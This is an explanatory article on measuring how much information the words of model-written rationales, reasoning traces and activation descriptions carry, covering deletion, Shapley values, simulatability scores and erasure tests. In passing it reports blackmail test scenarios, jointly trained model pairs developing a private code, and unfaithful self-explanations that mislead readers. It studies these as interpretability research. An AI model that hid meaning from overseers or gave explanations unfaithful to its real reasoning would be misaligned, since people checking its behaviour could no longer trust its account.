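# Which words of a model-written explanation carry information

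## What it means for words in an explanation to carry information

Large language models, the programs behind assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude, write text one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time. A model that judges a film review can give reasons for its verdict, and a model will often write out the steps before answering a sum. With some extra training, a model can also describe in English what another model's internal numbers represent. People read all these kinds of explanation to check how models reach their answers. But some of the text is padding, some is false, and it is hard to tell from fluent prose which words matter. Researchers therefore delete, change or regenerate parts of the text and measure the effect.

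A *rationale* is a short justification of an answer. A model that labels a review negative might add that the reviewer calls the plot tedious, or might just pick out the word "tedious". A *reasoning trace*, or chain of thought, is the step-by-step text a model writes before its answer. In *Humans Perceive Wrong Narratives from AI Reasoning Texts*, Levy, Elyoseph and Goldberg (2025) used traces for school maths problems. In one, the model begins "Okay, let's see. James is doing sprints, right?" and then works towards a weekly distance.

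While a model processes text, each of its layers turns every token into a long list of numbers called an activation. The later layers compute with these lists, so the lists must contain what the model has worked out so far, but a person can't read it from the numbers. An *activation description* puts an activation into words. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained one model to write such descriptions and another to rebuild the activation from the description. They gave Claude Opus 4.6 the opening of a couplet, "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and took the activation at the end of the line. The description mentioned a comic verse that would probably end in "rabbit", a word the model had not yet written.

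### Load

The load of a stretch of text (a word, a sentence, a claim) is the amount by which some score changes when a researcher alters that stretch and leaves the rest alone:

load(s) = score(explanation) − score(explanation with s altered)

The idea predates its use on model-written prose. In *Explaining by Removing*, Covert, Lundberg and Lee (2020) reviewed 26 methods for explaining a model's predictions and showed that all of them simulate the absence of part of the input. The methods differ in how they remove that part, which behaviour of the model they measure and how they summarise the results. The formula above is the simplest way to summarise them. Covert and colleagues trace the reasoning to John Stuart Mill's method of difference, which compares two cases that are alike in every respect but one.

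A score also needs a *reader*, which the formula doesn't show. The reader takes in the explanation and produces the result to be scored. It may be a person, a second model, the same model as it continues writing, or the program that rebuilds an activation. The load may be different for a different reader.

Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, gave this dependence a mathematical form. In classical information theory, an intercepted message in cipher holds a great deal of information about the enemy's plans, because someone with unlimited computing power could decrypt it. For everyone else it holds almost none. Xu and colleagues therefore first fix the set of predictors an observer can use. Usable information is the smallest expected prediction error within that set without the message, minus the smallest with it. Under this definition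 decryption creates information, which is impossible in the classical theory. Usable information is never negative, because the set must always contain a predictor that ignores the message. A single fixed reader has no such alternative predictor, so a misleading sentence can make its predictions worse, in which case the sentence's load is negative.

The sprint trace shows how far two readers can diverge. In the problem, James runs 3 sprints 3 times a week, 60 metres each, and the trace contains the sentence "Each sprint is 60 meters." Levy and colleagues asked people which of four earlier sentences the model needed to write it. The answer was "Hmm, let me break this down step by step"; when that sentence was deleted, the model continued differently. Deleting the more obvious choice, a sentence that restates the problem and includes the 60 metres, made no real difference, presumably because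 the question was still in the model's input. Over 50 such questions, 80 participants chose correctly 29% of the time, where guessing would give 25%.

Whether words carry information depends as much on what is measured as on the reader. Levy and colleagues measured the change in one later sentence. They did not test whether the final answer changed, and the "Hmm" sentence may well have no effect on it.

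A step can also be redundant for one model and necessary for another, so a claim that a step is redundant should specify the reader. In *How Much Thinking is Enough?*, Zhai, Yan and colleagues (2026) cut correct traces short and asked models to answer immediately. On competition mathematics, Qwen3-30B-Thinking could lose, on average, the last 91% of the steps in its own traces and still answer correctly. GPT-4o-mini, reading the same traces, could lose only the last 31%.

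### Five ways to alter a sentence

Here is an explanation of the sprint problem in five sentences.

1. James runs 3 sprints in each session.
2. With 3 sessions a week, he runs 9 sprints.
3. Each sprint is 60 metres long.
4. Nine sprints of 60 metres come to 540 metres.
5. So James runs 540 metres a week.

Suppose a researcher wants to measure how much information sentence 3 carries. *Deletion* removes the sentence and its claim, leaving the other four sentences unchanged and no sign that anything is missing. Deletion doesn't always work when the reader is a model that continues the text. Levy and colleagues could not test the sentence directly before the one they were observing, because if that sentence is deleted, the model will write it again.

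*Redaction* gives "Each sprint is [REDACTED] metres long." This removes the number but keeps its place in the sentence, the grammar and the topic. The mark also reveals that a number is missing, so a capable reader may look for it and, in this case, find it in sentence 4.

*Paraphrase* keeps the meaning but changes the wording, as in "Every one of his runs covers sixty metres." If the score falls, the reader was relying on something other than the sentence's ordinary English meaning.

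A *counterfactual edit*, or flip, changes one fact in a sentence, as in "Each sprint is 80 metres long." It leaves the rest of the sentence alone, so it is the most precise of the five when it works. Here the edited sentence also contradicts sentence 4. A reader that answers 720 has followed sentence 3. A reader that answers 540 may have ignored sentence 3, or may have noticed the contradiction and trusted the later sentences, and the score alone doesn't show which. Flips also need checking, because Dingeto (2026) found in *Train the Model, Not the Reader* that an edit that changes more than its target claim can inflate the apparent dependence several times over.

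*Resampling* keeps sentences 1 and 2 and has the model repeatedly write everything from sentence 3 onwards afresh, including the conclusion. It therefore compares sets of answers. *Thought Anchors* (2025) compares final answers over 100 continuations, according to whether the model wrote the sentence in question or one with a different meaning. But removed content can come back. A model that leaves the 60 metres out of its third sentence will tend to include them in its fourth, and Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025), in *Thought Branches*, had to resample repeatedly to keep a removed idea out of the rest of the trace.

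### Text unlike anything the reader has met

Several of these operations produce text that nobody would write. Models learn from ordinary text, so their training may not determine how they respond to a sentence with missing words.

Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021), in *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*, explain what goes wrong when measuring how important a word is to a text classifier. In their clearest example, someone trains BERT, an older language model, to label single words as positive or negative, then measures a word's importance by replacing it with a mask token. The training data for this task never contained the mask, so the model's response to it depends largely on design choices and the random initial weights. The tester then subtracts this accidental response from every word's score.

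Earlier critics complained that one cannot tell whether the score falls because information is missing or because the input is strange. Hase and colleagues think this distinction doesn't matter for one particular trained model, because the replacement caused the fall either way. They object instead that people expect the number to reflect what the model has learned to treat as evidence, when it partly reflects the random seed.

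The proposed remedy is to train the model on heavily masked inputs alongside intact ones, which lowered accuracy by an average of 0.7 points across six datasets. That is acceptable for a small classifier, but the remedy is much less attractive for a finished large model, because retraining produces a different model from the one in question.

Edits to reasoning traces can also underestimate load. Macar and colleagues call an edit *on-policy* if the model could plausibly have written the new text at that point, and *off-policy* otherwise. In test scenarios where a model may resort to blackmail, they inserted sentences meant to discourage it. Handwritten sentences had almost no effect, while sentences with the same meaning that the model had produced in context had much larger effects. A low load measured with an off-policy edit may only mean that the reader ignored the edit.

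### When two sentences do the same job

A second difficulty comes from the arithmetic and arises even when the wording is natural. Suppose the reader sees the five sentences without the question, and the score is 1 if it gives 540 metres and 0 otherwise. Suppose first that this reader can copy a total but cannot multiply. Sentences 4 and 5 both contain the total, so if we delete either one, the reader copies the total from the other and the score stays at 1. Each of these sentences therefore has a load of 0, although deleting both would bring the score down to 0. Covert and colleagues warn that removing features one at a time can give near-zero scores to correlated features that matter a great deal as a group.

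If we permanently remove sentences 4 and 5, a reader that can multiply needs both the nine sprints from sentence 2 and the 60 metres from sentence 3. Deleting either one lowers the score from 1 to 0, so each has a load of 1. The loads therefore add up to 2, although the explanation's total score is 1.

The *Shapley value*, which the mathematician Lloyd Shapley introduced in 1953 for dividing the proceeds of a joint venture, divides credit among the sentences so that the total is right. The sentences are added to an empty page one by one, and each is credited with how much it raises the score. A sentence's Shapley value is its average credit over all possible orders. Whichever of sentences 4 and 5 is added first raises the score from 0 to 1, and the other adds nothing. Each comes first in half the orders, so each gets 0.5. Sentences 2 and 3 also get 0.5 each, because the score rises only when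 the second of them is added. The values always add up to the score of the full text minus the score of the empty page, and a sentence that never changes the score gets 0.

| | Delete one sentence | Keep only one sentence | Shapley value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Either sentence suffices (4 and 5) | 0 each | 1 each | 0.5 each |
| Both sentences needed (2 and 3) | 1 each | 0 each | 0.5 each |

However, the Shapley values in the last column are the same in both rows, so they can't be used to tell two spare copies from two indispensable halves. Telling them apart requires a test such as deletion and retention together. *ICE* (2026) runs both tests on reasoning traces, deleting steps in one and keeping only a few in the other, and compares the results with those for randomly chosen steps.

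When the multiplying reader gets all five sentences, deletion gives each a load of 0. Sentence 1 never helps, because sentence 2 already contains the nine. The other four can be added in 24 orders. Sentences 4 and 5 each make the difference in 10 of those orders, for a Shapley value of about 0.42, and sentences 2 and 3 each do so in 2, for a value of about 0.08. Sentences 2 and 3 had no value for the reader that could only copy.

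Calculating Shapley values exactly requires the score for every subset of sentences, which means 32 subsets for five sentences and over a billion for thirty. *SalaMAnder* (2025) reduces the computation by sampling and by treating whole mathematical expressions as single units. Many studies still use deletion; *Local Causal Attribution of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) does so by default and lists this among its limitations. Deletion and Shapley values can give very different results even without outright duplicates. *Semantic Cooperative Games for Contribution Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) reports a case in which three cooperating AI agents received 3, 11 and 0 points by the reference method, and 0, 8 and 0 when the test removed one agent at a time.

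Real traces look highly redundant by the deletion test. Zhai and colleagues deleted single steps from correct traces and found that the answer flipped for 80 of 8,507 steps on competition problems and for 125 of 3,042 on grade-school ones. The share never exceeded 8.9% for any combination of model and problem set. They conclude that over 90% of steps are individually dispensable, but this does not show that the steps could be deleted together, since sentences 4 and 5 above are individually dispensable too. The model could also still see the problem in every test. In one trace of 86 steps, the first step was enough for the right answer, but the truncation test always kept at least one step, so we can't tell how often the model would have answered correctly with none.

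### Convincing, true and faithful

Load is easy to confuse with whether an explanation is true, whether it is convincing, and whether it correctly describes where the answer came from. Suppose the model had seen the sprint problem in training, recalled 540, and then written the five sentences above. Each sentence would be true, and most people would find the explanation convincing, but it would be wrong about how the model got the answer.

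Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, use *plausibility* for how convincing an explanation is to people and *faithfulness* for how accurately it reflects the reasoning behind the model's output. They treat faithfulness as a matter of degree and doubt that a strictly faithful explanation will ever be found. Truth is separate from both. *Benchmarking Faithfulness* (2023) quotes a definition by Camburu, who warns against mistaking a sound argument for the task for a description of the model's own decision process. Usage varies, which causes some confusion. For example, *How robust are natural language autoencoders* calls a claim plausible when it is true of the text the model was processing.

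Jacovi and Goldberg argue that people cannot judge whether an explanation is faithful. If people understood the model well enough to judge, they would not need the explanation, so their ratings measure plausibility. Better decisions by users don't show that an explanation is faithful either. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users find the highlighted words more convincing, so they trust the model at the right times and make better decisions. The highlights give these users useful information about whether the model is right, but none about how it decides.

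*Towards Faithful Natural Language Explanations* (2024) found a positive correlation between plausibility and faithfulness on two datasets, with GPT-4o judging plausibility. But it tested few models, and the larger ones tended to write better explanations overall, so model size could account for much of the correlation.

Whether a sentence is true doesn't determine whether it carries load. A true sentence has no load if the reader already has its content, while a false one can carry load if the reader has learned to rely on it. Suppose training rewards a writer and a reader jointly for communicating totals, and they come to use "James wears red shoes" for any total above 500. The sentence is false, but changing it would make the reader's answer wrong. Dingeto calls such wording a private code and found it in all five ordinary training runs of small model pairs. The pairs described activations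 from invented stories and market scenes, where the true content was known exactly.

| | Has load | Has no load |
|---|---|---|
| **True** | "Each sprint is 60 metres long", for a reader that must multiply and has no total to copy | "James runs 3 sprints in each session", when sentence 2 already gives the nine |
| **False** | "James wears red shoes", for the reader trained to take it as a signal | "James trains in the rain", an invention that the reader passes over |

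All four cells can contain claims, but they need not contain equally many. When Fraser-Taliente and colleagues deleted single claims from activation descriptions, deleting a true claim damaged the rebuilt activation more, on average, than deleting a false one. The pattern was too noisy to confirm any single claim. Anthropic's *Natural language autoencoders* states that nobody knows what an activation encodes, so nobody can check a description against it directly. A reader can check whether the couplet mentions a carrot, but needs other evidence to tell whether the activation held a plan to write "rabbit".

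Load and faithfulness also differ, even when the reader is the model under study. Macar and colleagues point out that a trace can influence what a model does without straightforwardly explaining what goes on inside it. Conversely, a rationale written after the answer may describe the model's reasoning perfectly and still have no load on the answer, because the answer came first. Any load it has must come from what a second reader can do with it.

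## What a second reader can predict from a written rationale

A rationale that comes after the answer can still help someone else to predict that answer, and this is something researchers can test. A second model, the *simulator*, reads a question and predicts what the first model answered. It then predicts again with the rationale in front of it. The difference is the simulatability gain:

gain = accuracy with the rationale − accuracy without it

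This is the load of the whole rationale when the simulator is the reader. The simulator has to match the first model's answer even when that answer is wrong.

Hase, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Leakage-Adjusted Simulatability*, used T5-Base, a small language model, as the simulator and trained it on the first model's answers. During training they sometimes hid the question and sometimes the rationale, so the simulator had already seen inputs without a rationale before it was tested. They used two datasets of human explanations, CoS-E and e-SNLI. CoS-E has multiple-choice questions about common sense, and e-SNLI has pairs of sentences, where the task is to decide whether the first implies the second, contradicts it or does neither.

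### Rationales that give the answer away

One CoS-E question asks what might happen to marathon runners who push themselves too hard, and the choices are passing out, death and exhaustion. A model chose exhaustion and wrote, "if you are running too hard, you are likely to be exhausted." The simulator failed to predict the model's answer from the question alone but succeeded once it had the rationale, so this rationale gets the highest possible gain. But the rationale mostly repeats the question and the answer, and "The answer is exhaustion" should get the same gain.

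Hase and colleagues test for answer leakage by giving the simulator the rationale without the question. If the simulator can still predict the answer, the rationale leaks. By this test, about 85% of the human explanations in CoS-E leak, and about 97% of those in e-SNLI. Throwing out leaking rationales would therefore leave few to study. Hase and colleagues also don't regard leakage as a fault in itself, since good explanations usually give some sign of what they explain.

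Leakage-adjusted simulatability (LAS) computes the gain separately for leaking and non-leaking rationales, then weights the two equally in an average. Suppose 90% of the rationales leak, and the gain is 40 points on those and −2 points on the rest. The pooled gain is 0.9 × 40 + 0.1 × (−2) = 35.8 points, while LAS is (40 − 2) / 2 = 19 points.

The correction is rather crude. In the leaking group, the simulator can predict the answer from the rationale alone, so it will nearly always predict it when given the question as well. The gain in that group is roughly the share of answers the simulator could not predict from the question alone, which depends more on the questions than on the rationales. Half of the LAS score comes from this group. The other half may come from very few examples, about three in a hundred if rationales leak as often as the human ones in e-SNLI.

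Still, LAS shows things that plain accuracy does not. On e-SNLI, one model's rationales let the simulator predict 99.97% of its answers, but their LAS was only 4.3 points (±4.1). With another model's rationales, the simulator was right 93.7% of the time, but their LAS was −15.8 because the few that did not leak the answer tended to mislead the simulator. Human explanations scored 4.3 on e-SNLI and 14.7 on CoS-E.

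People seem to prefer explanations that leak the answer. When crowd workers rated the explanations, the best predictor of a high rating was whether the simulator could get the answer from the explanation alone, and ratings did not follow LAS. The simulator also differs from a human reader. Three of the researchers did the simulation task themselves on 600 examples, and how much an explanation helped them on a given example had a correlation of only 0.29 with how much it helped T5. The automatic score for a single rationale is therefore a weak guide to what a person would learn from it.

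### Usable information in bits

For a single example, the accuracy gain can only be −1, 0 or 1. If the simulator is right both times the gain is 0, even when the rationale has turned a hesitant guess into near certainty. Usable information, also called V-information, avoids this by using probabilities. In the notation of Xu and colleagues, V is the set of permitted predictors, and f[X](Y) is the probability that a predictor f gives to the true answer Y after reading a text X. Then:

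H_V(Y | X) = the smallest average of −log₂ f[X](Y) that any f in V can reach

I_V(X → Y) = H_V(Y | ∅) − H_V(Y | X)

Here ∅ is an empty text. The quantity −log₂ p measures surprise: it is 0 bits if the predictor was certain of the answer, and 1 bit if it gave the answer a probability of one half. In practice V is usually everything that one kind of model can become through further training. Researchers train the model twice, once with the text and once with the empty text, and use these two versions as the best predictors. Ethayarajh, Choi and Swayamdipta (2021), in *Understanding Dataset Difficulty with V-Usable Information*, compare the two versions on a single example:

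PVI(x → y) = log₂ g′[x](y) − log₂ g[∅](y)

where g′ has trained with the text and g without it. This pointwise score can be negative.

A rationale should get credit only for information the question does not already provide. *Conditional probing* (2021) gives both predictors the baseline text, so repeating that information gains nothing. Suppose the predictor gives the answer a probability of 0.80 after reading the question, and 0.95 after reading the rationale too. The rationale has added log₂ 0.95 − log₂ 0.80, or about 0.25 bits. The accuracy gain would be 0, since the predictor ranked the answer first both times. The same rise of 15 percentage points from 0.05 to 0.20 adds 2 bits, and a fall from 0.80 to 0.40 subtracts 1 bit. When the baseline already gives 0.80, even a perfect rationale can add only 0.32 bits.

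### REV and its baseline sentence

Chen, Brahman and colleagues (2022), in *REV*, use a baseline that already contains the answer. They turn the question and answer into one statement, such as "Personal mushrooms can be kept fresh in the refrigerator", and measure what the rationale adds to it:

REV(x, y, r) = log g[r, b](y) − log g′[b](y)

Here x is the question, y the answer, r the rationale and b the baseline sentence. The predictors g and g′ are versions of a larger T5 model, one trained with human rationales and one without. The definition does not specify the base of the logarithm; base 2 would give bits. A score near zero means the rationale adds nothing to the baseline sentence, and a negative score usually means the rationale points to another answer.

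REV can separate rationales that all mention the answer. One question is how a dog is likely to communicate with another dog, and the answer is "bark". The human explanation, which describes a bark as a dog's sharp cry, scores 2.11. The knowledge-base sentence "Bark is covering" scores −4.37. Over 250 questions, the human explanations averaged 1.14 and the knowledge-base sentences 0.26. Chen and colleagues also had people judge rationales from four sources. REV ranked the sources in the same order as the people did, while LAS reversed two of them.

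Human explanations average 0.79 on ECQA, a better set of explanations for the same kind of common-sense question. That is surprisingly high, because if b contains the answer, g′ should predict it with near certainty, and the ceiling should leave almost no room for a rationale to help. The reason is probably that neither predictor is given the question. From the sentence about mushrooms alone, g′ has to identify which part was the answer. A rationale about refrigerators helps with that, but so does one that merely repeats the question, because the answer is the part of the sentence that isn't repeated. Jiang, Lu and colleagues (2024) found in *RORA* that repeating the question gets a REV score of 0.436, while ECQA's human explanations got 0.284 in their main comparison. REV therefore partly rewards help that people judging a rationale don't need, since they have normally read the question.

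REV also doesn't measure whether the answer is right. Of two older models, GPT-3 answered 77% of the questions correctly and LaMDA only 59%, yet LaMDA's reasoning had the higher average score, 0.99 compared with 0.92. Each model's rationales supported its answers about equally well whether those answers were right or wrong.

### Training a reader to ignore leaks

RORA puts the question back into the baseline and trains the reader to disregard words that leak the answer. First, a very simple classifier learns to predict answers from rationales alone. It is too weak to follow an argument, so the words it relies on probably leak the answer. A second model then rewrites those words once for each possible answer, so that "The answer is True" also appears as "The answer is False", while the correct label stays the same. The reader trains on all these versions, with a penalty for relying on anything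 that helps predict the label in one version but not in another. The score is the average increase in the correct answer's log probability over a model that sees only the question.

Jiang and colleagues tested this on StrategyQA, a set of yes/no questions that come with relevant facts. For a question about whether Chuck Norris could ride a horse, the facts are that he is a person, that horses are bigger than people and that people can ride horses. A good measure should give the facts a high score, and that score should barely change when someone adds "The answer is True". The rows below use different scales, so scores can only be compared within a row. RQ, an earlier measure, is the plain gain in accuracy at predicting the correct answer.

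| Measure | Facts | Facts plus answer | Question and answer restated | Answer only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RORA | 0.115 | 0.119 | 0.043 | 0.038 |
| RORA without its leakage steps | 0.121 | 0.673 | 0.505 | 0.673 |
| REV | −0.038 | 0.145 | −0.005 | 0.147 |
| LAS | 0.024 | undefined | 0.131 | undefined |
| RQ | 0.138 | 0.406 | 0.376 | 0.406 |

Only RORA scores the rationales as it should. LAS is undefined in two columns because every rationale leaked the answer, leaving no second group to average. The 0.673 in the second row is close to 0.693, the natural logarithm of 2, which is all the information in an evenly balanced yes/no answer. Without the leakage steps, simply stating the answer scores close to the maximum, and giving the facts scores less than a fifth of that.

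Blacking out the giveaway words would be simpler, but Jiang and colleagues found in pilot experiments that models can exploit the gaps. For example, the blank in "He [blank] ride it yesterday" probably hides "didn't", because the verb would be "rode" if he had ridden it.

RORA's scores for individual rationales also correlate better with human ratings than REV's do (0.36 against 0.05), though the correlation is still modest. RORA ranked the rationales correctly over a wide range of settings, but an extremely strong penalty makes the reader unlearn the useful content and pushes every score towards zero. Like REV, RORA does not measure whether a rationale is true.

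### Predicting the answer to a different question

Leakage matters much less if the simulator has to predict the answer to a different question. *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026) distinguishes *forward simulation*, where the input stays the same, from *counterfactual simulation*, where the simulator sees the original question, answer and explanation and then predicts the answer to an altered question. In the counterfactual case, the simulator already has the original answer, so repeating it in the rationale doesn't help.

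Chen, Zhong and colleagues (2023), in *Do Models Explain Themselves?*, a different group from the one behind REV, applied this to free-text explanations. If a model says that eagles can fly because all birds can, a reader will expect it to say that penguins can fly too. For each explanation, language models wrote related questions. Readers then decided what answer the explanation implied for each, or that it implied none. *Precision* is the share of implied answers that the model actually gave:

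precision = implied answers that match the model's / all implied answers

GPT-4 said that it was hard to get a BLT (a bacon sandwich) in Casablanca because Morocco is mostly Muslim and people there seldom eat pork. This explanation sounds sensible and implies that pork belly is also hard to find there, but GPT-4 said that it wasn't when asked.

On StrategyQA, precision ranged from 77% to 84% across two models and two ways of asking for explanations, compared with 50% for chance. Precision fell from 83.4% to 38.2% when the researchers made a model justify the answer it had rejected, so the measure does respond to bad explanations. But it barely correlated with how plausible people found the explanations (about 0.02), although the raters agreed with one another reasonably well (about 0.38). Chen and colleagues conclude that training models to please human raters may not make their explanations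 more precise.

Precision has no baseline, which is a serious gap. A reader might have predicted most of the answers without any explanation. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026) therefore has people and models predict twice, first without the explanation and then with it. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, do the same on a larger scale and divide the gain by the room for improvement:

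NSG = (accuracy with − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

If accuracy rises from 70% to 79%, this normalized simulatability gain is 9/30, or 30%.

The questions come from tables of real records. For example, a model might read a description of an employee and predict whether she will soon leave the company. The altered question is another real record that differs in at most two features, because edits written by a language model can describe patients who make no medical sense. Across 18 models and 7,000 pairs of questions, explanations raised the accuracy of five simulators by 3.8 to 10.8 points. This is an NSG of 11% to 37%, which means the best explanations corrected about a third of the simulators' mistakes.

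Explanations by other models helped less, even when those models were stronger and had given the same answer. Mayne and colleagues take this as a sign that models have privileged knowledge of themselves, but the result may not require that. A model that gives overtime a lot of weight when it predicts who will quit may also tend to mention overtime when it writes about quitting, even without access to how it decided. In either case, the words carry information about the model that wrote them.

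Some explanations mislead readers. For each model tested, 5% to 15% of explanations were followed by a wrong prediction from all five simulators. In one dilemma, GPT-5.2 chose to let a car continue straight and kill four men rather than swerve and kill four women, citing a principle of not taking active measures. When the sexes were swapped, the model chose to swerve.

*Would this change your answer?* (2026) has a much less encouraging result. It covers mistakes and unusual behaviour on open-ended prompts, where no short list of features could explain the answer. Its five simulators ranged from the small Gemma-3-12B to Claude Opus 4.8. Explanations by two Qwen models, one of them very large, did not improve the simulators' predictions. After further training, the models made confident, specific claims about what would change their behaviour, many of them wrong. These claims helped weak simulators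 and hurt strong ones, presumably because the strong ones were already predicting well enough for the claims to lower their accuracy. The gains on tables of records may therefore be weak evidence about explanations of a model's behaviour in ordinary use.

### From whole rationales to single phrases

All these scores are for whole rationales. The usual way to get down to a word or phrase is to delete it and score the text again. Ethayarajh and colleagues define a version for a word t in texts of a given class:

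load of t = average of log₂ g′[x](y) − log₂ g′[x without t](y)

The researchers applied this subtraction to classifier inputs, but it also works on a rationale if the question is included both times. In a set of social media posts labelled for hate speech, the full text contained 0.724 bits of information about the label. When the researchers deleted everything except 50 potentially offensive words, 0.490 bits remained, about two thirds.

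The formula uses the same g′ before and after the deletion, because training a new model for every word would take too much computation. The predictor is therefore given texts with missing words, although it was not trained on such texts. Retraining was practical when Ethayarajh and colleagues altered every text in the same way. When they put the words of e-SNLI's sentence pairs in random order, the average information for pairs where one sentence implies the other fell only from 1.19 to 1.13 bits. For that predictor, nearly all the information came from which words appeared rather than from their order.

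Pointwise information can also be used to score the steps of a chain of reasoning. *Measuring Pointwise V-Usable Information In-Context-ly* (2023) cites work that did this and found that the scores followed the expected flow of information in good chains. *IAPO* (2026) goes down to single tokens and uses the result to train models to reason more briefly. It scores each token by how much it reduces uncertainty about the final answer, given the question and all earlier tokens:

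score of token t = I(answer; token t | question, earlier tokens)

These scores add up to the information in the whole text, but they depend heavily on order. In the sprint example, a reader that can only copy totals gets everything it needs from sentence 4, so sentence 5 scores nothing because it comes after sentence 4. A Shapley value would instead average over all the orders. The highest-scoring tokens, kept on their own, do not always best preserve the information in the original, although *IAPO* states that they do. For a reader that has to multiply, "Each sprint is 60 metres long" may score well because the number of sprints, nine, came just before it, but without that number the reader cannot work out the total.

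Researchers can also choose spans by their function. In *Do Vision-Language Models Understand Visual Persuasiveness?* (2025), GPT-5 divided rationales about images into three kinds of span, including the visual evidence and the step that connects this evidence to the message. The researchers then removed one kind at a time. Removing some kinds made the reading models less likely to call an unpersuasive image persuasive, so the removed text had been making their judgements of those images worse. The effect varied between kinds of span and between models. The order of the spans mattered little.

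### Predicting a model without describing how it works

A high score shows that the second reader can use the explanation to make predictions, but the first model may never have used it to reach its answer. Chen, Zhong and colleagues expected explanations written before the answer to be more precise than those written afterwards, because only an explanation written first could have influenced the answer. On StrategyQA, precision for GPT-3.5 was 77.3% when the explanation came first and 76.8% when it came afterwards. For GPT-4, the figures were 81.1% and 83.9%. The explanations' usefulness for prediction therefore did not depend on the model having written them first.

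Mayne and colleagues start from the principle that a faithful explanation should help an observer predict the model's behaviour on related inputs. This depends on the observer, since, as Chen and colleagues remark, a model's raw weights are a perfectly faithful account of it, but no human can predict anything from them. It is even less safe to assume that an explanation is faithful because it helps an observer predict behaviour. Suppose again that a model answers the sprint problem by recalling 540 from its training data, then writes out the five correct sentences. Its rationale would score perfectly in forward simulation. It would fail on a counterfactual question with four sprints per session, because the rationale implies 720 metres and a model that had only memorised the original would still answer 540. But suppose instead that a model multiplies 3 by 60 to get the distance per session,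 multiplies that by 3 sessions, and then writes that it first counted nine sprints. Its rationale would predict every answer correctly, whatever numbers the question contained, and would still be wrong about how the model reached them.

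## Erasing the input words that an explanation names

A rationale can predict a model's answers well without describing how the model reached them, but researchers can test some rationales on the model itself. Suppose a model labels a film review negative and gives the word "tedious" as its reason. If that is the reason, erasing "tedious" should change the label or at least lower the model's confidence in it, and the model should still answer "negative" when given only the word "tedious". These tests change only the input, using the explanation to decide which words to erase.

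### Comprehensiveness and sufficiency

DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019), in *ERASER*, turned these two expectations into scores. ERASER is a collection of seven datasets, including film reviews and reports of clinical trials, in which people have marked the passages that support the right answer. Let x be the input, r the words that the rationale picks out, and m(x) the probability that the model gives to its original answer after reading x. Then:

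comprehensiveness = m(x) − m(x without r)

sufficiency = m(x) − m(r)

A high comprehensiveness score means that the model's prediction depended on the erased words. For sufficiency, however, a score near zero is good, because it means that the probability barely changes when the model is given only the rationale.

Suppose a classifier gives the following probabilities that a review is negative. The word in bold is the rationale.

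| Review | Full text | Word erased | Word alone | Comprehensiveness | Sufficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A **tedious** film | 0.90 | 0.50 | 0.88 | 0.40 | 0.02 |
| A **tedious**, incoherent film | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.88 | 0.05 | 0.07 |
| **Not** a good film | 0.90 | 0.10 | 0.55 | 0.80 | 0.35 |

In the second review, "incoherent" does the same job as "tedious", so erasing only one of them has little effect. The 0.05 in the second row therefore does not show that the model ignored "tedious". In the third review, the model needs "not" and "good" together. As with sentences in a reasoning trace, it takes both scores to tell redundant words from words that the model needs together.

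Many explanation methods give every word an importance score without marking where the rationale ends. To test these methods, DeYoung and colleagues erased the top 1%, 5%, 10%, 20% and 50% of words and averaged the results. They did the same with words in random order. On film reviews, random erasure lowered the probability by 0.058 on average. Erasing the words ranked highest by LIME, a method that fits a simple model to many altered copies of the input, lowered it by 0.187.

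Attention weights, which control how much a network draws on each word, fell in between, at 0.129, although they matched human-marked passages better than LIME did. On the clinical trial reports they matched those passages far better than random scores did (0.506 against 0.014), yet erasing the words they ranked highest had no effect (−0.002). That classifier was poor at its task, so the result may not hold for better ones, but it shows that an explanation can match people's markings far better than chance while naming words that have no measurable influence on the model.

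Erasing words to explain a neural network goes back at least to Li, Monroe and Jurafsky (2016), in *Understanding Neural Networks through Representation Erasure*. They scored a word by the relative change in the log probability of the correct label when they erased it. In the best of their three networks for judging film reviews, "masterpiece", "sweetest" and "dreadful" scored highest. Some words had negative scores, which means the network did better without them. One was "skip" in "skip work to see it at the first opportunity", because the word usually counts against a film.

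Li and colleagues also looked for the smallest set of words whose removal changes the label. Trying every combination takes too long, so they trained a second network to choose which words to erase. Whenever the label changed, the network received a reward of 1 divided by the number of erased words. With large language models, researchers can use the simpler method of asking the model for the words.

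### Asking the model which words to erase

Madsen, Chandar and Reddy (2024), in *Are self-explanations from Large Language Models faithful?*, first had a model classify a text. They then asked it for one of three kinds of explanation:

- a list of the most important words, which a program replaced with [REDACTED];
- a copy of the text in which the model had redacted those words itself;
- a *counterfactual*, meaning a copy with as few edits as possible that should get the opposite answer.

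Finally, they opened a new session and asked the model to classify the altered text. A counterfactual passes this self-consistency check if the model gives the opposite answer. The other two pass if the model answers "unknown", an option the question always includes. The session has to be new because a model that has just read a request for a positive review might answer "positive" for that reason alone. The check needs only the model's written answers, so it also works when a company does not reveal its model's probabilities.

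The results varied by model, task and kind of explanation. With Llama 2 70B, counterfactuals worked only for film reviews, while word lists worked only for a test of whether one text implies another and for simple questions about where a character is. On film reviews, the most reliable kind of explanation was the counterfactual for Llama 2, the word list for Mistral 7B and the redacted copy for Falcon 40B. These findings are out of date, since all the models are from 2023 and much weaker than current ones. But it is probably still true that success with one kind of explanation, or on one task, does not guarantee success with another.

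An explanation can also pass the check while revealing very little. One reviewer called a film about the outlaw Ned Kelly awful and complained about Kelly's Irish accent. Llama 2 70B was supposed to make as few edits as possible, but it wrote a whole new review that called the film a must-see. It then classified this review as positive, so the explanation counted as faithful even though it did not show which words had made the original negative. A model could likewise pass the redaction check by blanking out the entire text, though Madsen and colleagues did not see this happen.

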